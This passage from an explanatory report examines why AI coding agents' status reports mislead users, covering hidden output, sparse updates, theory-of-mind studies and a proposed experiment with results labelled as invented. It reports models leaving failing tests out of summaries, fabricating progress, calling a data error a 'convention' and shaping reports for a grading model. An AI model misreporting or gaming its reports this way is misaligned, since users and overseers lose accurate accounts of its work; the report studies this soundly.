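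The guide also includes an instruction to check every claim of progress against a tool result. Anthropic reports that this nearly eliminated fabricated status reports in its tests, even on tasks designed to elicit them. The overnight report would pass this check, because the agent can confirm from the log that the script ran without errors on what it called the target.

### Output that only the model can see

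A model can also be wrong about what is on the user's screen. Some products collapse or hide command output, and Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* warns that the model might run a command to "show" the user something the interface never displays.

The overnight report's "as shown above" could mislead the user in this way. Suppose the agent's last command prints the database's name and then the number of orders. This output comes just before the report in the agent's context, so "as shown above" is accurate from the agent's point of view, and repeating the name seems unnecessary. But the interface displays only the last line of the output, the number of orders. The user assumes the agent meant that number and never opens the hidden line, which has the word "test" in it.

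If the interface had displayed nothing, the user might have asked what "above" referred to. Displaying only part of the output is riskier because that part can seem to be everything "above" refers to.

The agent in this example lacks evidence about what the user can see, because its context contains the command's output but may contain nothing about how the product displays it. Liberman's question about Fable 5 may have failed for the opposite reason, since he could see a note in the app that Claude perhaps could not. Anthropic recommends that each time the interface hides some output, the developer's software add a note telling the model that only it can see that output and that it should put anything the user needs to read in its reply.

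Developers can also give Fable 5 a tool that displays a message directly, for text that the user must see exactly as written. Anthropic warns that the model rarely uses this tool unless the developer tells it when to.

### Fewer updates in later versions

Anthropic says that Fable 5.1 uses little unexplained jargon, but that its prose is sometimes denser than Fable 5's, with longer sentences and fewer paragraph breaks. It also writes fewer updates during long tasks, especially at higher effort settings, and its final message may cover only the last step. If the migration agent finished by counting orders, its report might include little besides the count.

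The developer's settings and prompts can also cause the silence. Fable 5.1 writes short notes between tool calls about what it has found and what it will do next, but users see them only if the developer changes a default setting. Some developers also still use prompts written for earlier models that gave too many updates, with instructions such as "hold all findings for the final response".

Undelivered notes could cause a false belief in much the same way as hidden output. The agent might write "Running this on the test copy first" in a note that the user never receives. When it later writes its report, it could find the note in its context and treat the test copy as already mentioned. Anthropic does not describe such a case, but it suggests instructing the agent to close with a recap that makes sense to someone who reads only the last message, which would help here.

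Sparse updates are still a problem in Fable 5.2. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* notes that this version sometimes writes few updates during long runs and may make its first tool call without saying what it will do. It recommends asking for regular updates and an opening line. If the migration agent opened with "I'll run the script on the test copy", the user could correct the plan before the work began.

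### What the system card reports about readability

People who tried Fable 5's underlying model before its release complained that it produced "dense, difficult-to-follow writing in places" and volunteered less explanation of its ongoing work. Anthropic says none of the pilot users' feedback was entirely new compared with past models. It presents these complaints as informal reports and gives no count.

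In a test reported in the system card, Anthropic gave Claude Fable 5 records of coding work that contained clear problems, such as failing tests, and asked it to summarise the work. It left out the problems slightly more often than the earlier Claude Opus 4.8 but much less often than the other Claude models tested, some of which did so more than half the time. The test did not measure whether users would understand the problems that the summaries mentioned.

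In another example from the card, a script for analysing 42 user records treated two people with no recorded age as 0 years old. Opus 4.8 fixed the error and told the user. Mythos 5 left the zeros in and reported that it had kept its result consistent with "that convention", though it added that the zeros pulled the statistics down. The report is easy to read, but "convention" suggests that someone had chosen to count missing ages as zero.

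In some training environments, another model grades how Claude presents its coding work, so Claude may also write its reports partly for that grader. When Anthropic weakened Claude's internal representations of being graded in these environments, Claude less often flagged minor decisions as judgment calls, advertised its own good conduct or declared that it had followed the user's instructions. These representations were much less active in real use within Anthropic, so they may have little effect on the reports users receive.

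A formatting rule may also explain some of the density. In *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt* (2026), Drew Breunig, who writes about AI on his own website, calls Fable 5 and Opus 5 "terrible writers". He complains that they pack short points into dense paragraphs, like bulleted lists without the bullets. He attributes this partly to the system prompt, Anthropic's standing instructions to the model, which discouraged bullets without explaining why. Anthropic relaxed that rule for Fable 5.1.

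### "Claudish" and its translator

People have nicknamed the English of Claude and other coding agents "Claudish". In the University of Waterloo's *Q and A with the Experts*, the computer scientist Yuntian Deng says it uses compact technical vocabulary to describe fairly complicated relationships very concisely. Typical expressions include "gated on", meaning dependent on, and "load-bearing", meaning that other things rely on it. Deng found that many of these terms already existed in different technical fields. Claude can draw on all of those fields at once, but few readers know the vocabulary of more than one or two.

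Deng built a translator and a dictionary of common expressions to help people read such text. The translator has had over a million views on the social network X, which shows wide interest in the subject but doesn't measure how many people struggle with agents' reports. He points out that people who learn the style no longer have to keep asking an agent to explain itself. Some also start to use the style themselves, and Deng has caught himself calling things "byte-identical".

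Expressions that people learn in this way can become common ground between them and the agent, but only if the expressions come up in many sessions. No dictionary could explain "R2", which referred to one repair on one night, and few people would think to look up "target".

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5*, a guide for developers, describes the model as concise, direct and task-oriented by default, and notes that products for customers may need explicit instructions about giving reasons. OpenAI's older *GPT-5.2 Prompting Guide* includes a check for high-risk answers, in which the model finds unstated assumptions and makes them explicit. This check could help the migration agent if it recognised that "target" relied on an assumption about what the user knew. Neither piece of advice addresses references to things the user never saw.

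### Confusion and unnoticed misunderstanding

Most of the complaints about Claude's writing are about text that readers know they don't understand. These readers lose time, but they can ask for an explanation. A user who misunderstands "target" has no reason to complain until the release fails. Pilot users' complaints and the popularity of a translator are therefore evidence of confusion, but we can learn little from them about misunderstandings that users don't notice.

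Anthropic's guidance gives no measured rate of either problem, with or without the recommended instructions. The two rates could move in opposite directions. A user who sees an unfamiliar label such as "R2" may ask what it means and then learn about the test copy as well. A fluent report that refers to "the database" gives them less reason to ask. A company that tracked only requests for clarification could see fewer of them and conclude that its reports had improved, even if more users had false beliefs.

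Tests of programming ability could miss the problem too. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* reports that the company removed over 80% of the system prompt of Claude Code, its coding agent, for models such as Fable 5, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. An evaluation that scores only the code would show no loss even if the model's reports had become harder to understand.

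Anthropic advises people to show their prompt to a colleague who knows little about the task, because a prompt that confuses the colleague will also confuse Claude. The same test would work for an agent's report if the colleague also had to say which database had changed, because a reader who has misunderstood the report won't seem confused.

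## Whether weak listener modelling is the cause: the cases compared

Weak listener modelling would produce a false belief in two steps. First, the model fails to account for what the listener knows and leaves out or obscures something the listener needs. Then the listener draws a false conclusion from the message. To test both steps, a study would have to examine how the model represents the listener, check that the message is accurate, and find out what the listener believes afterwards.

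The table shows how much of this path each of the ten cases covers. The last column lists where the model could have failed: too little evidence about what the person knows, a wrong inference from that evidence, or a correct judgment that the model doesn't use.

| Case | Person the model had to consider | Was the model's statement accurate? | Did anyone measure a listener's belief? | Where the failure could lie |
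|---|---|---|---|---|
| False-belief stories | A character | Often not, on altered stories | No | Inference |
| FANToM | Someone who missed part of a conversation | Often not | No | Inference |
| SimpleToM | A character unaware of a fact | Yes about awareness, often not about behaviour | No | Use |
| Role-played characters | The character the model speaks as | Yes, but the character couldn't have known it | No | Mostly use |
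| KaBLE | A user who states a belief | Often not, when the belief was false | No | Use |
| Presumed shared knowledge | A conversation partner | Mostly unchecked | No | Evidence, because models rarely ask |
| Explanations and caveats | Readers with different backgrounds | Mixed | Partly, through ratings of what they learned and how far a claim applied | Inference |
| Medical chatbots | Adults acting as patients | Mixed | Yes | Evidence or inference |
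| CtxGap | A supervisor | Unchecked, apart from what was missing | No, a model answered in the reader's place | Inference or use |
| Claude Fable 5 reports | A user returning to a long task | No measured rate | No | Evidence or inference |

No case has evidence for every step from a model's weak listener modelling to a listener's false belief. Only the medical studies asked people what they had concluded from a model's answer, and the chatbots in the trial sometimes gave wrong answers, so accurate statements can't have caused all of the participants' mistakes. Nobody asked those chatbots what they expected participants to conclude. The best evidence about how models infer what other people think comes from stories and games, where no real person acted on the answer. Several other causes could therefore explain why people misunderstand models' messages.

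### Other possible causes

Training may reward short, confident or pleasing answers regardless of what the reader knows. The most direct evidence comes from the studies of presumed shared knowledge, where one small model got worse at timing its questions and acknowledgments as preference training went on. A model trained this way could correctly judge that the user doesn't know about the test copy and still not mention it, because raters prefer reports that simply say the task succeeded.

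Brevity alone can't explain the CtxGap result, because rewritten reports of the same length conveyed more. It also doesn't explain why most models in the study of advice on quitting smoking gave self-described experts fewer facts than novices, since a general habit of brevity should shorten everyone's answers. Yousefi and colleagues suggest that the models may take a claim of expertise as a sign that the user already knows the basics. Brevity and listener modelling could also work together. The two Claude models wrote the shortest answers, at about 195 words compared with about 1,120 for the Gemini models, and their answers differed most between experts and novices. A model that writes short answers has to leave some facts out, and what it assumes about the reader may determine which ones. This is a conjecture, as there are only six models to compare.

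Reminding the model, just before it writes, that the user doesn't know about the test copy could separate the two causes. If the model has judged correctly what the user knows but failed to use that judgment, the reminder should reduce the omissions. If it has learned to prefer reports of plain success, the reminder should make little difference, and the omissions should be rarer in a version of the model saved before preference training.

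Missing evidence is harder to separate from weak listener modelling, because listener modelling can also fail for lack of evidence. The Claude Fable 5 reports are the best support for this explanation, because an agent may have no way of knowing which output the interface hides. Experimenters could test the two explanations by adding a clue that a careful person would understand, such as a message from the user mentioning that they are new to the project. If the agent only lacked evidence, the clue should fix its report. Having people write reports from the same material would show how much the clue reveals.

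A model may also lose track of details in a long context. CtxGap doesn't settle whether this caused the agents' reporting failures. The reports failed to convey more than twice as many facts after the fourth instruction as after the first, but there were also more facts to report by then. Xu and colleagues found that the gap between what agents could answer and what their reports conveyed was largest after the second instruction, at 47.2 points, and had fallen to 35.9 points after the fourth. That last instruction asked about remaining risks, which may have prompted the agents to mention more. The agents' good answers to direct questions don't rule out that they lost track of details while writing the reports, because a specific question identifies the details to look for.

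If length is the cause, adding irrelevant log lines between the database's address and the report should make omissions more common, and repeating the address just before the report should make them rarer. If weak listener modelling is the cause, repeating the address should help little, and could even make omissions more common if the agent then treats the address as something the user has just seen.

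The listener may simply not pay attention. Many participants in the medical trial didn't list a correct condition that the chatbot had suggested. Similarly, *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) found that people who built websites with a coding agent understood the code less well than those who used a chatbot, and that completing the task correctly was a poor guide to how well someone understood the code. People may have less reason to study the code when they hand over more of the work.

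Attention doesn't guarantee understanding, though. In *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* (2025), participants closely watched an agent operate a web page, yet many lost track of whether it was running, had hit an error, had stopped or was waiting for them. One mistook a technical description of the page for the agent's reasoning, then gave a wrong account of what the agent had done. Paying readers for correct answers would help separate the causes, because payment should reduce mistakes about facts the report states but can't help readers find facts it leaves out.

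Finally, the model may misunderstand its task, which is how Nguyen and Salim explain the errors on KaBLE. Nine of their ten models gave the user's false claim more attention (a measure of how much each word influences the next) when they failed to acknowledge the user's belief. A coding agent might similarly take "report back" to mean "say whether the script worked". If so, telling it that the user will use the report to decide whether to release the software should help, even if this tells it nothing about what the user knows.

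### Evidence from inside the models

*Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) used probes to look for beliefs in models' internal activity. Probes are simple classifiers trained to detect a property from that activity. According to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, the probes could separately identify what a story's character believed and what an all-knowing reader would believe, in two models with about 7 billion parameters. Shifting the internal activity in the directions the probes had found changed the models' answers, even on theory-of-mind tasks the probes had not been trained on.

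This shows that a model can keep someone's belief apart from the facts and use it in an answer. But the internal representations favoured the all-knowing reader's belief. The textbook cites later work in which irrelevant details of the prompt also changed how the model represented other people's beliefs, while its representation of the all-knowing reader's belief stayed fairly stable. Neither study tested whether models represent users in the same way, but if they do, they will represent what a user knows less reliably than they represent the facts.

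In November 2026, Sahin and colleagues reported how Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model, produces its answers to false-belief questions. In one story, Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue, and its owner later drives it to Juniper Lane. Alice either watches the move or has already left. The researchers built matching prompts about a photograph taken before or after the move. They also wrote short Python programs in which a variable is either a separate copy of a list, which keeps its old value when the list changes, or a second name for the same list, which changes with it.

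They then studied the model's attention heads, components that carry information from one part of a text to another. They recorded a head's output on a story in which Alice misses the move, and copied it into a story in which she sees it. The streets were swapped between the two stories so that both had the same correct answer, Juniper Lane. If the head only carried the name of a street, copying it would change nothing. If it carried the information that Alice's belief was out of date, the model should shift towards Elm Avenue:

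effect = [s(Elm) − s(Juniper)] after copying − [s(Elm) − s(Juniper)] before copying

Here s is the score the model gives to each street as its next word. Some heads in the middle layers signalled that a belief was out of date, and heads in later layers retrieved the matching answer. The same middle heads were also active for photographs and code. A signal taken from the photograph prompts shifted the model's answers about Alice 111% as much as a signal taken from other belief stories, and a signal from the code shifted them 75% as much. The transfer from belief to code was weaker, and the belief signal had only 36% of the code signal's effect on code.

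The model therefore seems to answer these questions partly by checking whether a record of any kind still matches the world. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) had already described one way a model can retrieve the right answer. As Sahin and colleagues explain it, the model places the same marker next to a piece of stored information and at the later point where it uses that information, then matches the two markers.

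A general mechanism like this could help a speaker, since a user's beliefs about a project are also a record that may not match the facts. But each belief prompt asked directly what someone would do or say, so the results don't show whether the signal appears when a model writes to a user without being asked what the user believes, or whether it would then change the message. Sahin and colleagues also studied only two models, using simple stories.

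*Agentic Large Language Models* proposes a closer test in which researchers alter a model's represented beliefs while it plays a game such as Hanabi, where players see everyone's cards but their own and give each other hints. It reports no known experiment of this kind. For a coding agent, the equivalent would be to alter its representation of what the user knows while it writes a report and see whether the report changes.

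### Repairs, by what they change

Some repairs change what the model sees. A program that removed whatever a role-played character couldn't perceive stopped the leaks in Zhang's experiments. Asking the model to do the filtering worked less well, because it often removed too much. When Qwen3.8-27B had to filter a scene, it wrote only that "Casey says something in Japanese", even when the character understood Japanese. Across six models, filtering by the model made characters 41.2 points less likely to pass on private messages they were allowed to read, compared with 3.3 points for the program. A coding agent instead needs a note added to its context that records what the user has seen, such as the one Anthropic suggests about hidden output.

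Other repairs tell the model about the reader, such as SimpleToM's reminders and a rule Zhang added to some prompts, that the character knows only what it could perceive and understand. The rule reduced leaks by about 20 points but also made characters withhold more of what they were allowed to say. The smoking study's minimum set of facts, however, is the same for every reader, so if it prevents an omission, that doesn't show that a mistaken view of the reader caused the omission.

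Training can also help, though so far only modestly. Saxena and colleagues found that brief training on answered questions added between 1.3 and 5.5 points to what reminders achieved on SimpleToM. The training material also mattered on Hi-ToM, the test of beliefs about beliefs, where two of the three models scored 13.0 and 15.7 points higher after training on correct answers than after training on the stories alone. None of these experiments trained a model on what its readers went on to believe.

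A repair can also change what the user sees rather than the model. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) tested PISTA, a system that pauses an agent's work and reveals each formula as the agent applies it. Users understood the changes better than with an ordinary agent, by their own account and on an objective measure. PISTA has no model of what a particular user knows, so its success shows that users' understanding of an agent can improve without better listener modelling.

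### Agents with a model of their user

The most direct way to improve listener modelling is to give an agent an explicit model of its user. In *ToM-SWE*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) paired a coding agent with a second agent that reads the user's past sessions, keeps notes on the user's goals and habits, and advises the coding agent. On a test where simulated users with a history of earlier sessions gave vague instructions, the pair solved 59.7% of the tasks, compared with 18.1% for the coding agent alone. In a three-week trial, 17 professional developers fully or partly accepted 86% of the second agent's suggestions.

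Those suggestions were about what the developer wanted, such as "keep your code edit minimal". The notes cover the user's intentions and preferences, and a system could get all of these right and still miss that the user had never heard of the test copy. Zhou and colleagues measured completed tasks, accepted suggestions and the satisfaction of simulated users, but not what developers understood about the agent's work.

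*UserHarness* (2026) tracks beliefs more closely by having a model fill in a ledger of what each person has observed and now believes. One rule is that people act on their beliefs and "not hidden truth". But its tests were theory-of-mind tasks about characters, not conversations with users.

*What Do You Think I Think?* (2026) comes closest to the problem of false beliefs. Thirty people each taught a rule to a learning agent. One version of the agent estimated what the teacher believed about its progress and changed its feedback when it detected a mistaken belief. Teachers made fewer premature attempts to end the lesson with this version, though the difference was only marginally significant. Such an attempt suggests that the teacher wrongly thinks the agent has learned the rule, so the number of attempts indirectly measures false beliefs. The teachers also rated how confident they were that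 they understood what the agent knew, but these ratings don't show whether they were right.

The studies with explicit user models measured task performance, preferences or confidence, while the studies that tested people's understanding of an agent's work, such as the spreadsheet study, had no user model. An experiment that combined an explicit user model with a test of people's understanding could test whether weak listener modelling causes false beliefs.

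### An experiment that could decide

Zhang's twin design, applied to the migration report, would vary which database the script ran on. This experiment instead keeps the log the same, with the script always running on the test copy, and varies only what the agent learns about the user:

- In some runs, a note says that the user set up the test copy that morning.
- In others, the note says that the user has never heard of the test copy.
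- A third set has no note, but the user's request includes a clue: "I joined the team today and haven't opened the project yet."
- The remaining runs have neither a note nor a clue.

Each report goes to a different person, chosen at random, who knows nothing about the test copy. That person reads the request without the clue, then reads the report, and says which database changed or answers "can't tell." People earn money for correct answers, which gives them a reason to read carefully. The experimenters discard any report that contains a false statement.

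Both notes mention the test copy, so a difference in their effects can't come from merely drawing the agent's attention to it. The invented example below has 300 reports in each group. In it, 80% of readers form the false belief when the report leaves out the test copy, and 10% do when the report includes it.

| What the agent learns about the user (invented results) | Reports that mention the test copy | Readers who think the live database changed |
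|---|---|---|
| Set up the test copy | 90 | 177 (59%) |
| Nothing | 120 | 156 (52%) |
| The clue | 150 | 135 (45%) |
| Has never heard of the test copy | 270 | 51 (17%) |

The effect of the agent's picture of the user is the difference between the two notes:

effect = P(F | "set up the copy") − P(F | "never heard of it") = 59% − 17% = 42 points

Here F is the false belief that the live database changed. With groups of this size, the margin of error would be about seven points either way. The log and the readers' knowledge are the same throughout, so a result like this would show that an agent's assumptions about what its reader knows can cause or prevent a false belief.

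The runs without a note or clue show what the agent assumes by default. The weight w, similar to the one Camerer and his co-authors used for the curse of knowledge, is 0 if the agent writes as it would for someone who has never heard of the copy, and 1 if it writes as it would for the person who set it up:

w = (52 − 17) / (59 − 17) = 0.83

In these invented results, the agent by default writes almost as though the user knew about the copy. The clue lowers the share of misled readers by only 7 points, compared with 35 for the plain note, so missing evidence would explain little of the problem. To find out why, the experimenters could ask the agent in a separate call whether the user knows about the copy. Suppose it correctly answers "no" in 105 of the 150 runs in which it had the clue and still didn't mention the copy. Then in 70% of those omissions the agent would have judged correctly what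 the user knew but failed to use that judgment, and in the rest it would have failed to judge correctly.

Other results would favour the rival causes. If training had taught the agent to leave out complications whatever the reader knows, it would mention the test copy about equally often in all four groups. If readers weren't paying attention, the groups would differ in how often the reports mentioned the copy but not in how many readers were misled. Even in the invented results, 27 of the 51 misled readers in the last group had a report that mentioned the copy, so weak listener modelling can't explain those mistakes unless the wording didn't suit those readers. Testing each group with both a short and a long log would show whether length matters.

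An agent could treat "has never heard of the test copy" as an instruction to mention the copy, without working out what the user would otherwise believe. The clue is a better test of whether the agent works this out, because it doesn't mention databases or copies. An agent that responds to it has to infer that someone who hasn't opened the project won't know what its settings contain.
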